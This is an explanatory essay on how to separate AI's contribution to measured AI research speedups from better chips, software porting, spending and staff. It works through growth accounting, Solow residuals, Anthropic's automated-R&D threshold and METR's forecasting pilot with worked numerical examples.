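# Separating AI's Contribution from Hardware, Porting and Investment in Measured Research Speedups

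## What counts as AI's contribution to a speedup

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems. AI systems now do part of this work by writing code, setting up experiments and helping to interpret the results. So when AI models improve faster than before, or engineers finish a chip design sooner than they used to, some of the gain may come from AI. Some may also come from faster hardware, rewritten software, more money or more people. Attribution means dividing the gain among these causes, and the first step is to state exactly what sped up and what it is being compared with.

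*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI R&D into four activities: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running the experiments, and analysing the results. These activities use researchers' labour, data and two kinds of compute. Researchers use experiment compute to test ideas and training compute to train a model. Software progress means getting more capability from the same training compute through better algorithms, data and training methods. Effective compute, a common measure of overall progress, is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress.

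### The rival causes

A speedup in AI research or in chip design can have at least six causes:

- Better chips. The same program runs faster, or costs less to run, on newer hardware.
- Software porting, which means rewriting an existing program to run on different hardware, such as graphics processors, without changing what it computes. Graphics processors also run most AI models, so it is easy to mistake a gain from porting for a gain from AI.
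- More spending. A company can buy more chips of the same kind and run more experiments.
- More staff.
- A one-off change of method, after which progress runs at a new pace for reasons unrelated to who (or what) does the research.
- AI systems doing research work that people would otherwise do, or that nobody would have done.

The causes can overlap within a single project. Suppose an engineer uses an AI model to port a simulation program to graphics processors, and the program then runs twenty times faster. If the engineer would have done the port anyway, AI's contribution is the engineering time it saved, and the credit for the twentyfold gain goes to the porting and the hardware. If the port was too tedious for anyone to attempt by hand, AI arguably deserves credit for much more of the gain.

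Forecasters probably overlook a change of method more easily than any other cause of a speedup, because it doesn't appear in budget or headcount figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated on four metrics. On three of them, two separate trends fit best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then a trend roughly two to three times as steep. Within the same few months, developers used more computation to run the models, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning (training by reward), and had the models produce reasoning text. These changes could all have happened without AI doing any research. The fourth metric showed no acceleration, so whether there is a speedup to explain can depend on the metric.

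### Tasks, researchers and overall progress

Claims about AI speedups come at three levels, and a large number at one level can be a small number at the next. Take a task that makes up 20% of a researcher's work, and suppose that AI makes it ten times faster. The task now takes 2% of the original time. The researcher saves 18% of the total, the same work takes 82% as long as before, and the speedup for the researcher is 1/0.82, or about 1.22. More generally, if a task takes a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

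$$\frac{1}{1 - p + p/s}$$

times faster, a rule that computer scientists know as Amdahl's law. Even an infinitely fast tool for this task would give only 1/0.8, or 1.25.

The calculation assumes that the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work, which people rarely do when AI makes part of it take almost no time. Someone who used to draw one chart may now ask an AI model for ten. Drawing all ten by hand would have taken ten times as long as drawing one, but the researcher wouldn't have drawn the other nine, and they may not be worth much. Researcher uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the useful output of a researcher's working time, should count the ten charts by their value rather than by the hours needed to draw them by hand.

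This ambiguity affects published figures. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reported a productivity uplift of about 4x among its technical staff from a model named Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* sets out four things that such a figure could mean:

- Serial labour acceleration: the company would be just as happy if everyone worked four times faster at everything, meetings and thinking included, with no AI help.
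- Parallel labour acceleration: the company would be just as happy with four times as many people of similar skill, again with no AI help.
- Current work acceleration: last week's work, done again without AI, would have taken four times as long.
- Fraction of work done by AI, for example the share of lines of code that AI wrote (three quarters, if one naively turns that share into a factor of four).

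Serial acceleration is the strongest claim and comes closest to researcher uplift as defined above. A company with four times the staff gets much less than four times as much done, because people have to coordinate and some steps must wait for others. Current work acceleration counts all ten charts. The fraction of work done by AI is hard to convert into any of the other measures. Redwood Research notes that AI doing 90% of the work can be far less useful than a tenfold serial acceleration.

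The top level is the progress speedup, which is the overall pace of capability improvement divided by a stated baseline pace. It is normally smaller than researcher uplift, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, and because part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which don't grow when researchers work faster. On Redwood Research's rough assumptions, a 4x serial acceleration would make overall AI progress about 1.75 times as fast. The exact conversion is contested, but "4x" and "1.75x" can describe the same situation, so anyone reporting a speedup has to state which level it refers to.

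### The choice of counterfactual

A measured speedup compares this year's pace with an earlier one. AI's contribution compares this year's pace with the counterfactual pace, which is how fast progress would have been without the AI tools and with everything else as specified. Nobody observes the counterfactual pace. Either the measured speedup or AI's contribution can be large while the other is zero. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that more automation is needed just to keep the current pace going as easier improvements run out. Progress would then look steady even though AI contributed a great deal. A surge of spending could also double the pace while the AI tools add nothing.

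"Without the AI tools" still leaves several worlds to choose from. Take an imaginary laboratory whose best model gained 12 points this year on a capability index, a single score that combines many benchmarks, and suppose that its managers could somehow know what would have happened otherwise:

| World to compare with | Points gained | AI's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tools, and the money saved stays unspent | 6 | 2.0x |
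| No AI tools, and the money goes to more staff | 7 | 1.7x |
| No AI tools, and the money goes to more experiments | 8 | 1.5x |
| Last year's AI tools | 10 | 1.2x |

All four answers are correct, for different purposes. Comparing with last year's tools shows how much the newest model adds. Comparing with staff or experiments shows whether the company spends its money well. Comparing with no AI at all shows how far AI research already depends on AI, but this is the hardest comparison to estimate, because a company that had never had the tools would have hired and organised itself differently.

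Developers also use AI models to generate training data, and Chan and colleagues note that such data is increasingly important to AI R&D. A "no AI" baseline therefore has to specify whether it removes these models along with the coding assistants. If it does, whole training methods may disappear, and AI's contribution would look enormous for reasons that have little to do with automated researchers. Redwood Research allows for a softer version in which staff keep "only 2020 AIs", which sets the cutoff by date.

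Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes a tenfold uplift as a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research that much however many people it hired. If that is right, AI compares very well with extra staff partly because extra staff are a poor substitute for speed. AI will probably compare less well with extra experiment compute, because the chips that run AI assistants could run experiments instead.

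### Why AI and hardware are hard to separate

AI labour runs on chips, so a company that buys more of them can run more AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) to write its code, as well as train larger models and run more experiments. The purchase then shows up as growth in both computing and AI labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, which means the share started at 1% or less. The paper treats this growth as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research, which seems right. But the agents ran on research compute, so subtracting the contribution of computing first also subtracts part of AI's contribution.

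Suppose a laboratory's research pace starts at 1.0. New chips alone would raise it to 1.2, and AI agents on the old chips would raise it to 1.1. Together they raise it to 1.5, because the new chips can run far more agents. Removing the agents would then lower the pace by 0.3, and removing the chips instead would lower it by 0.4. These losses add up to 0.7, more than the total gain of 0.5, because both include a joint effect of 0.2 that exists only when the chips and agents are used together. Further measurement can't show that this effect belongs to either one alone. A careful attribution would therefore give the agents' share as a range, from 0.1 (what they add alone) to 0.3 (what is lost without them).

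Historical estimates of the returns to research effort have a similar problem. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that these estimates come from years in which computing grew rapidly. Software progress and computing rose together, so rising compute may have driven or enabled the gains that economists credit to better software. Any growth accounting, the method of dividing an output's growth among the growth of its inputs, has this weakness.

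### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

Two organisations have tried to state a speedup claim precisely enough to act on or to forecast. One is Anthropic, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version that took effect on 8 July 2026 contains a threshold for automated R&D. Anthropic will treat the threshold as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress for reasons that probably relate to automation.

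Dramatic acceleration has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in aggregate AI capabilities at double both the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it saw over at least three model generations before such contributions. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than headcount, compute or general productivity, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that a continuation of the trend would probably bring still more acceleration.

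Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain in effective compute. Twice that rate is an 81-fold gain and not an 18-fold one, because the yearly gains multiply. There are several ways to reach 81:

- Compute still grows threefold and algorithms improve 27-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, software progress runs at three times its old rate.
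- Compute and algorithms each grow ninefold, so both run at twice their old rates.
- Compute grows 27-fold and algorithms improve threefold, as before. Extra hardware explains the entire acceleration.

The total is the same in all of them, so the condition about causes is needed to tell them apart. That condition is also the vaguer of the two. Anthropic uses the words "plausible" and "substantially" but gives no minimum share for AI, so two people who agree on every number could still disagree about whether the middle kind of growth meets it.

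Anthropic has changed its baseline since April 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.1) compared progress only with the rate the company would expect without significant AI contributions. If easy improvements ran out and progress without AI fell to half its old rate, but AI tools restored the old rate, the rate would have doubled under the April wording but not under the July wording, because it would be no faster than the best earlier rate. Anthropic made the change with such cases in mind, reasoning that if a slowdown from other causes keeps offsetting AI's contribution, one might well expect the trend to continue rather than accelerate. The company wants the threshold to mark the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI), and concedes that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

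The July wording looks like an improvement for its own purpose, but the threshold no longer measures AI's contribution. AI could be doubling the pace of research relative to the counterfactual without meeting it. The words "observe or expect" also matter. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), when Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

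### The "3X acceleration" pilot

The other attempt is a forecasting exercise. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (METR, 2025) describes a pilot run by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records in forecasting competitions, how likely effective compute was to grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Matching that growth in two years would triple the exponential growth rate, so Anthropic's illustrative baseline of a ninefold gain per year would become 729-fold per year. The experts' median answer was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

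To measure growth in effective compute between two models, forecasters were to estimate how much more compute than the earlier model used a team would have needed to match the later model with the earlier model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them to the larger scale. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute grew fourfold. "The same performance" is hard to define because no single benchmark can fairly compare models of very different ability. Older studies often used accuracy at predicting text, which misses what reasoning models gained from later stages of training. The pilot's standard was instead how a hypothetical panel of experts would judge the models' relative economic value, so there is no actual verdict to consult.

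METR saw signs in the written rationales that some participants had understood the terms differently. The write-up itself gives two baselines for the threefold increase. The formal question uses 2018 to 2024, while the introduction describes it as three years of recent progress, from before ChatGPT to GPT-5, happening every year. If AI progressed faster in one period than in the other, "3X" means a different rate of progress under each baseline. With so few participants, a couple of misreadings could noticeably shift a median.

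A larger problem for attribution is that effective compute includes spending on hardware, so a large enough building programme could produce the 3X acceleration with no help from AI researchers. The forecasters thought a marked acceleration in physical compute was unlikely and expected that improvements made after the main training run were the most likely to speed up, but the question would resolve the same way whatever the cause. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats the 20% and 8% in a passage on how far AI-assisted automation will accelerate research. Readers could easily mistake these figures for the probability that AI causes the acceleration, which neither group gave.

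The conditional forecasts come closer to measuring AI's contribution. When the organisers asked participants to assume that AI systems outperform people on open-ended, month-long research projects, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, from 20% to 20.5%. Such a rise suggests that forecasters see a link between automation and acceleration, but it doesn't isolate a causal effect, because a world in which AI can do month-long projects probably also has more computing and more investment.

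### What a forecast question has to fix

A forecast question is resolvable if people who disagree beforehand will have to agree on the answer afterwards. To be resolvable, a question about AI's share of a speedup has to specify an output measure, a baseline period, a counterfactual and a data source.

The output measure might be points on a named capability index, effective compute, or working days to finish a chip design of stated complexity. "AI progress" is too vague, because three of Epoch AI's four metrics showed acceleration and one didn't. The baseline needs start and end dates and should be long enough that one unusual model can't determine it. Anthropic's minimum of three model generations is a sensible rule. The counterfactual needs to specify which AI tools are absent, what happens to the money and chips they used, and whether AI's share includes its joint effect with hardware.

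Good questions often can't be answered because the data isn't available. Chan and colleagues list several quantities that would help, including researcher headcount, how companies divide their compute between uses, how researchers spend their time, and the share of R&D spending that goes to capital rather than labour. They think outsiders could start estimating headcount and the use of compute from public sources. Companies hold the more revealing records, such as internal productivity figures and logs of code changes. Giving outside reviewers access only partly solves this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers access to extensive internal data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

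A usable forecasting question might therefore set two conditions for a "yes". First, the best model that a named company releases in 2027 must improve on its best model of 2026, on a named index, by at least twice the company's average yearly gain from 2022 to 2024. Second, a named panel with access to the company's compute and staffing records must judge that the gain would have been at least a third smaller if the company's researchers had used only AI tools released before 2025 and the chips this freed had gone to experiments. The second condition still depends on judgement, but forecasters would know who was to make it and on what question.

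## Growth accounting applied to AI research

Growth accounting is the usual starting point for a panel that has to judge how much smaller a gain would have been without AI tools. Economists developed it to explain why national output grows faster than the labour and capital that produce it. The analyst measures the inputs, calculates how much growth they should have produced, and calls the remaining growth the residual. In AI research, the hope is that the residual includes AI's contribution.

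### Solow's decomposition

The economist Robert Solow set out the method in a 1957 paper, *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function*. Output $Q$ depends on capital $K$ (machines, buildings and tools), labour $L$, and a multiplier $A$ that stands for the state of technology:

$$Q = A \cdot F(K, L)$$

Over a short period, output can grow because $A$, $K$ or $L$ grows. How much a given growth in capital matters depends on the elasticity of output with respect to capital, which is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1% and nothing else changes. With $e_K$ and $e_L$ for the two elasticities and $g$ for growth rates, the three effects add up:

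$$g_Q = g_A + e_K\, g_K + e_L\, g_L$$

Statisticians can measure the growth of output, capital and labour, but nobody observes the elasticities or $A$. Solow got the elasticities from two assumptions, which *Notes for Solow (1957)*, a set of teaching notes, calls fundamental. One is that each input earns its marginal product, meaning that firms pay for a machine or an hour of work exactly what the last one adds to the value of output. If capital costs $r$ per unit and output sells at price $P$, then $r = P\,\partial Q/\partial K$, and capital's share of income is

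$$s_K = \frac{rK}{PQ} = \frac{\partial Q}{\partial K}\cdot\frac{K}{Q} = e_K$$

The share of income that goes to capital, which is in the national accounts, can therefore stand in for the elasticity. The other assumption is constant returns to scale: doubling both capital and labour doubles output. The two elasticities then add up to one, so knowing labour's share gives capital's by subtraction. The residual follows:

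$$g_A = g_Q - s_K\, g_K - s_L\, g_L$$

Suppose output grows by 5% in a year, capital by 6% and hours worked by 1%, and that capital receives 30% of income. Capital explains 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 points of the growth and labour explains 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 points. The residual, also known as the Solow residual or total factor productivity growth, is the other 2.5 points.

Solow applied growth accounting to US data from 1909 to 1949, when output per hour of work roughly doubled. About one eighth of the increase came from more capital per hour. Solow assigned the remaining seven eighths to technical change, by which he meant anything that let the same capital and hours produce more, including a better-educated workforce.

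Economists have since moved some things out of the residual. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, describes the usual split of growth in output per hour into labour quality (more skill or experience), capital deepening (more or better equipment for each worker) and the residual. Under this split a new data centre counts as capital deepening, so an analyst who looked for AI only in the residual would miss anything AI contributed as equipment. Automation can also be hidden inside the residual, and Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, break the residual down further to find it.

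### From income shares to research budgets

An AI company doesn't sell its research effort on a market, so there is no income to divide into shares. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gets around this by using shares of cost instead. Let $R$ be total research effort, which the company produces from inputs $X_i$ (such as staff and experiment compute) at prices $p_i$. If the company wants a given amount of research as cheaply as possible, it buys each input until the last dollar spent on any of them adds the same amount of research. Each price is then proportional to what the input adds, or $p_i = \mu\,\partial R/\partial X_i$, with the same $\mu$ for every input. Putting this into input $i$'s share of the budget gives

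$$S_i = \frac{\text{spending on input } i}{\text{total spending}} = \frac{X_i\,\partial R/\partial X_i}{\sum_k X_k\,\partial R/\partial X_k}$$

Under constant returns, the sum in the last denominator equals $R$ by Euler's theorem, so the expression reduces to the elasticity of research effort with respect to input $i$. The growth rate of research effort is therefore the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by spending. If a laboratory spends 60% of its research budget on experiment compute and 40% on staff, the elasticities are 0.6 and 0.4.

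Assuming constant returns is harmless at this stage because research effort is an index with no natural units. The analyst can put any diminishing returns into the next step, where effort turns into better software. The assumption of cost minimisation matters more. If a company misjudges what an extra researcher or chip is worth, its budget shares will reflect its mistaken estimates instead of the true values.

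The same result offers a shortcut, which is to subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of the whole research budget. But no standard price index fits, because compute gets cheaper quickly while researchers' pay does not. For the weighted average, the worst data gap is in spending on AI models that do research work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no public data on that share of the budget, which is the share most needed to estimate AI's contribution.

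### Effective compute: training compute plus software

To apply the method to AI progress, one does the accounting twice. The first round divides overall progress between bigger training runs and better software. If $T$ is training compute and $A$ is now the efficiency gained from software progress, effective compute is $A \times T$, and the growth rates add:

$$g_{\text{effective compute}} = g_T + g_A$$

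Software progress is the residual here. This round of growth accounting doesn't need cost shares because effective compute is measured in units of training compute, which fixes the elasticity at one.

Growth accounting for AI research needs a way to convert capability into compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates this conversion from two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the models share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. The paper measures capability by time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between training compute and time horizon was close to a straight line with an estimated slope of about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a time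 horizon about 2.8 times as long. If a new model reaches a horizon 2.8 times as long as its predecessor's with no more training compute, its software improvements were worth about a tenfold increase in compute. Two families are not much evidence, and the line levelled off somewhat for the largest models.

Rising compute may also have driven some of the gains credited to software. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that some of the most important innovations help more at larger scale, which is one way this could happen.

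Now take a hypothetical year in which effective compute grows 10 times and training compute grows 4 times. Software accounts for the remaining factor of 10/4, or 2.5. Its share of the year's progress is

$$\frac{\ln 2.5}{\ln 10} = \frac{0.92}{2.30} \approx 40\%$$

and training compute has the other 60%.

### Why the shares are in logarithms

Shares computed from ordinary increases depend on the order in which the causes are added, even though nothing about the laboratory changes. When training compute grows 4-fold and software efficiency grows 2.5-fold, effective compute rises from 1 to 10. If training compute is counted first, it raises effective compute from 1 to 4 and software then raises it from 4 to 10, so software gets 6 of the 9 units gained, or 67%. If software is counted first, it raises effective compute from 1 to 2.5 and gets only 1.5 of the 9 units, or 17%.

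Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor contributes the same amount whichever is counted first. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings, of which training compute supplied 2 and software 1.3. The shares are the same in any base of logarithm. Log growth also adds up correctly over several years, whereas large percentage growth rates do not. Solow's formula, which simply adds growth rates, works for growth of a few percent a year, but AI inputs can double or triple in a year.

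Solow's estimate that technology accounted for seven eighths of the growth in output per hour depends on the order in which capital and technology are added. Over the forty years, output per hour rose from $0.623 to $1.275, and the technology multiplier rose from 1 to 1.809. Solow divided the final output per hour by 1.809, which left $0.705, so he attributed about 8 cents of the 65-cent increase to capital and the remaining 87% to technology. This is equivalent to adding capital first and technology second. In the opposite order, technology's share is 77%, and calculated in logarithms it is 83%.

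Logarithms remove the ambiguity only when the effects of the causes multiply. In the earlier example of a laboratory with new chips and AI agents, chips alone raised the research pace to 1.2 and agents alone raised it to 1.1. Multiplying these gives 1.32, but the pace with both was 1.5, so a factor of about 1.14 cannot be attributed to either cause alone.

### The ideas production function

The 40% that went to software is not yet AI's contribution, since people with enough computers would have improved the software anyway. The second round of accounting therefore asks what produced the software progress. It starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones uses for the production of new ideas. In *Growth and Ideas* he gives it in essentially this form:

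$$\dot{A} = \nu\, L^{\lambda} A^{\phi}$$

$\dot{A}$ is the amount by which the stock of ideas $A$ grows per unit of time, $L$ is the number of researchers (adjusted for skill), and $\nu$ is a constant that sets the overall productivity of research. In AI research, $A$ is software efficiency.

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how the number of new ideas changes when more researchers work at the same time. When $\lambda = 1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of new ideas. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the number of ideas less than doubles because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

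The exponent $\phi$ describes the net effect of past discoveries on new ones. Earlier discoveries can make researchers more productive, which Jones calls "standing on shoulders", but they can also use up the ideas that were easiest to find. For example, a laboratory can gain only once from removing duplicated text from web training data, or from correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives both as examples of easy ideas that AI researchers have already used.

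The accounting uses the growth rate of $A$. Dividing the equation by $A$ shows that, with research input held fixed, this rate falls as software improves whenever $\phi$ is below 1, even if $\phi$ is positive. With $\phi = 0.5$, for example, making software four times as efficient doubles the absolute gain each researcher produces, but the base is four times as large, so the percentage gain halves. The quantity $1 - \phi$ is often written as $\beta$ and used to measure how quickly ideas get harder to find.

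Researchers also need computers. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that experiment compute is the only input that limits software progress, and in an appendix they add labour beside it. Replacing $L$ in the equation with a mix of experiment compute $E$ and labour, and dividing by $A$, gives the growth rate of software as

$$g_A = \nu\,\frac{\left(E^{\,1-\alpha} L^{\,\alpha}\right)^{\lambda}}{A^{\,\beta}}$$

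The new exponent $\alpha$ is labour's weight in research effort, and $1 - \alpha$ is the weight of experiment compute. If companies minimise their costs, these weights equal the budget shares given earlier. This form assumes that compute and labour can replace each other fairly easily, which researchers dispute.

### A worked residual

The next question is why software progress got faster. In the hypothetical example, suppose software efficiency rose by a factor of 2.5 this year and 1.44 last year. The natural logarithms of these factors are 0.92 and 0.37, so the growth rate of software is about 2.5 times what it was. This ratio matches this year's efficiency gain only by coincidence, and the rest of this section divides up the increase in the growth rate, not the efficiency gain. Over the same period, experiment compute tripled and the research staff grew by a factor of 1.3.

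Assume exponents of 0.45 for experiment compute and 0.55 for staff. I.e. there is no loss from duplication, since they add up to one. These values are illustrative and not estimates. The two inputs then explain a factor of

$$3^{0.45} \times 1.3^{0.55} \approx 1.64 \times 1.16 \approx 1.89$$

and leave 2.5/1.89, or about 1.32. In logarithmic shares, experiment compute explains 54% of the acceleration and staff explain 16%, with 30% left over.

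If the whole remainder were due to AI, this year's software growth without AI would have been 0.92/1.32, or 0.69 in logarithms, a factor of 2.0 instead of 2.5. Training compute grew 4 times either way, so effective compute would have grown 8 times instead of 10, and the progress speedup from AI would be 2.30/2.08, or about 1.11. AI would then account for 30% of the acceleration in software but only about 10% of the year's total progress, and a writer could put either figure in a headline.

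### When the remainder is an upper or a lower bound

The factor of 1.32 includes everything that changed the pace of software progress except growth in the two measured inputs. AI's true contribution could be smaller or larger than this factor, depending on what the analyst left out.

The remainder is an upper bound on AI's contribution if the accounting omits other things that sped up research. The company may have hired better researchers, bought better data, or switched to a new training method that would have helped even without AI. If the new method alone multiplied the pace of research by 1.2, AI's contribution would be the remainder of 1.32 divided by 1.2, or 1.1.

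If the omitted factors slowed research down, the remainder is a lower bound on AI's contribution. The most obvious such factor is that ideas get harder to find, which the calculation above ignored by leaving out $A^{\beta}$. Suppose that the software that researchers were trying to improve was on average twice as efficient this year as last year, and that $\beta$ is 0.5. Difficulty alone would then have cut the pace of research to 0.71 of what it was. AI would have had to offset that and also account for the remaining 1.32, so its factor would be about 1.87. AI's logarithmic share would rise to 68% and difficulty's would be −38%, so the shares would still add up to 100%.

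The remainder is also too small if the company's figure for experiment compute includes the chips that run AI agents. If the analyst left out both a new training method and the rising difficulty, the remainder is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

The exponents and the way of measuring inputs matter about as much. Each row below changes one thing in the original calculation, and every number is hypothetical:

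| Change | Factor explained | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.89 | 1.32 |
| Exponents of 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for staff | 2.15 | 1.16 |
| Duplication, with $\lambda$ = 0.7 | 1.56 | 1.60 |
| Experiment compute only doubled, once chips running AI agents are excluded | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Harder ideas, with $\beta$ = 0.5 and software twice as efficient | 1.34 | 1.87 |
| Experiment compute measured relative to training compute | 1.01 | 2.46 |

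The last row follows an alternative in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the best current ones. If so, the useful input is the number of such experiments the company can run, which depends on experiment compute divided by training compute. In the example, experiment compute tripled while training compute quadrupled, so the company could run only three quarters as many large experiments as before. Extra compute then explains none of the acceleration. I expect the truth for most laboratories to lie between the first and last rows, since many ideas can be tested on small models, but that still leaves a range from 1.32 to 2.46.

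One check can narrow the range, which is to run the same calculation on years before AI tools were useful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the equation for this. In the notation used here, the software growth rate itself grows at

$$\lambda\left[(1-\alpha)\,g_E + \alpha\, g_L\right] - \beta\, g_A$$

when nothing else changes. If software progress was steady in those years, this expression was about zero, so the growth in compute and staff was only just keeping up with the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose that experiment compute had been tripling and staff growing 1.3 times every year for several years, with software progress steady at 1.44 times a year. Another year of the same input growth would then be expected to leave the rate where it was. It would explain none of the 2.5-fold acceleration, and the analyst would have to look for the cause of the whole factor,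 in AI or elsewhere. A tripling of compute explains an acceleration only to the extent that it is faster than the growth that used to keep progress steady.

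## How the residual misattributes growth, and the corrections

In the worked example, growth in experiment compute and staff left a factor of 1.32 unexplained. That remainder is AI's contribution only if the analyst measured everything else correctly. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten 2001), a history of the method, repeats the economist Moses Abramovitz's description of the residual as a "measure of our ignorance". The residual contains real technical change, but also measurement errors, missing inputs and mistakes in the model. Economists have spent decades identifying these errors, and most have close equivalents in AI research.

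### Inputs that improve without growing in number

Jorgenson and Griliches (1967), in *The Explanation of Productivity Change*, argued that if economists measured outputs and inputs accurately, the residual would almost vanish. They started from conventional figures for the US private economy from 1945 to 1965 and corrected one type of error at a time:

| Correction (each added to those above it) | Residual, % a year |
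|---|---|
| None | 1.60 |
| Better weights for combining labour with capital, and consumption with investment goods | 1.49 |
| Better price indexes for buildings, equipment and inventories | 1.41 |
| Allowance for how intensively firms used labour and capital | 0.96 |
| Weighting each type of capital by its yearly cost of use instead of its purchase price | 0.58 |
| Weighting workers by pay at each level of schooling | 0.10 |

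With all the corrections, growth in inputs explained 96.7% of growth in output, up from 52.4%. The last correction, which adjusts labour for education, illustrates the principle best. Employers pay more for an hour of a graduate's work than for an hour from someone who left school early, so the graduate's hour should count as more labour. As the workforce became better educated, labour input grew faster than hours worked.

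The near-zero result did not hold up well. The residual was 0.72% a year, even after every correction, when the period started in 1953 instead of 1945. According to Hulten, the economist Edward Denison traced much of the disagreement to the choice of years and to the allowance for intensity of use. With those differences removed, the residual was far from zero. Jorgenson and Griliches had themselves called that allowance their study's most serious weakness. Economists nonetheless continued to adjust for differences among hours of work.

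An analyst who counts researchers by headcount makes the same mistake. Suppose a laboratory employs 50 junior researchers at $300,000 a year and 50 senior ones at $900,000, and a year later has 40 juniors and 70 seniors. Headcount has grown by 10%, but labour input, weighted by first-year pay, has grown by 25%. If labour has an exponent of 0.55, using headcount leaves about 7% of the new research pace unexplained, and the analyst could easily credit that to AI.

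The work that AI models do also needs a quality adjustment. If a company pays half as much per page of model output as last year, and each page is 40% more useful, the same work costs 0.5/1.4, or 36% of the old price. An unchanged budget then buys 2.8 times as much AI work, rather than twice as much. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) proposes a price index for AI that combines falling prices with rising capability in this way. Usefulness is the hard part to measure because market data don't include it.

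An analyst can also correct too much. Denison worried that if economists counted every rise in a worker's productivity as more labour, the residual would be zero by definition. Jorgenson and Griliches replied that they counted only changes in the quantities of different kinds of labour. AI can blur this distinction because, as Sytsma notes, tools that help less experienced workers can show up in the statistics as better labour. To separate AI's effect from changes in the workforce, the analyst should classify researchers by what they could do before they had the tools, and weight them by their pay from that period.

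### Progress that arrives inside new equipment

Solow's formula treats a new machine and an old one as the same kind of capital. Solow himself objected to this in 1960, pointing out that most innovations have no effect until someone builds them into new equipment and others buy it. *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell, 1997) separated progress that arrives through new equipment from improvements that make all inputs more productive.

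Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, explain the method. The stock of equipment $k_e$ changes according to

$$\frac{dk_e}{dt} = q\, i_e - \delta\, k_e$$

where $i_e$ is investment, measured by the consumption that people give up for it, and $\delta$ is the rate at which equipment wears out. The multiplier $q$ is the amount of effective equipment that one unit of investment buys. Nobody observes $q$ directly, but in a competitive market it is the inverse of the price of equipment relative to consumer goods. After adjustment for quality, that price fell by about 4% a year in the postwar United States, so $q$ rose by about 4% a year.

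In steady growth, this progress adds $\alpha_e g_q/(1-\alpha_e-\alpha_s)$ to output growth, where $\alpha_e$ and $\alpha_s$ are the elasticities for equipment and structures. With elasticities of 0.17 and 0.13 and $g_q$ of 4% a year, the contribution is 0.17 × 4/0.7, or about one percentage point a year. Greenwood and Jovanovic attribute 63% of output growth to better equipment and 35% to general improvements. Counting better equipment also makes capital grow faster, so the correction enlarges the already puzzling slowdown in the residual after 1973.

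Chips are an extreme case of such equipment. Suppose a laboratory replaces 10,000 chips with 10,000 new ones that run its experiments 2.5 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.45, the research pace rises by a factor of 2.5^0.45, or 1.51. An analyst who only counted chips would see no cause for this 51% speedup. Measuring compute in arithmetic operations removes most of the error, but a chip's advertised speed is a poor guide if memory or communication between chips limits how fast the experiments run. A better measure is how fast the old and new chips run the same sample of the laboratory's experiments.

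The comparison should be run with the software from before anyone adapted it to the new chips, and again with the adapted version. The difference between the two results is the gain from porting. If AI agents did the porting, their contribution depends on whether engineers would have done it without them, as in the simulation example at the start.

### Chips and people that work harder

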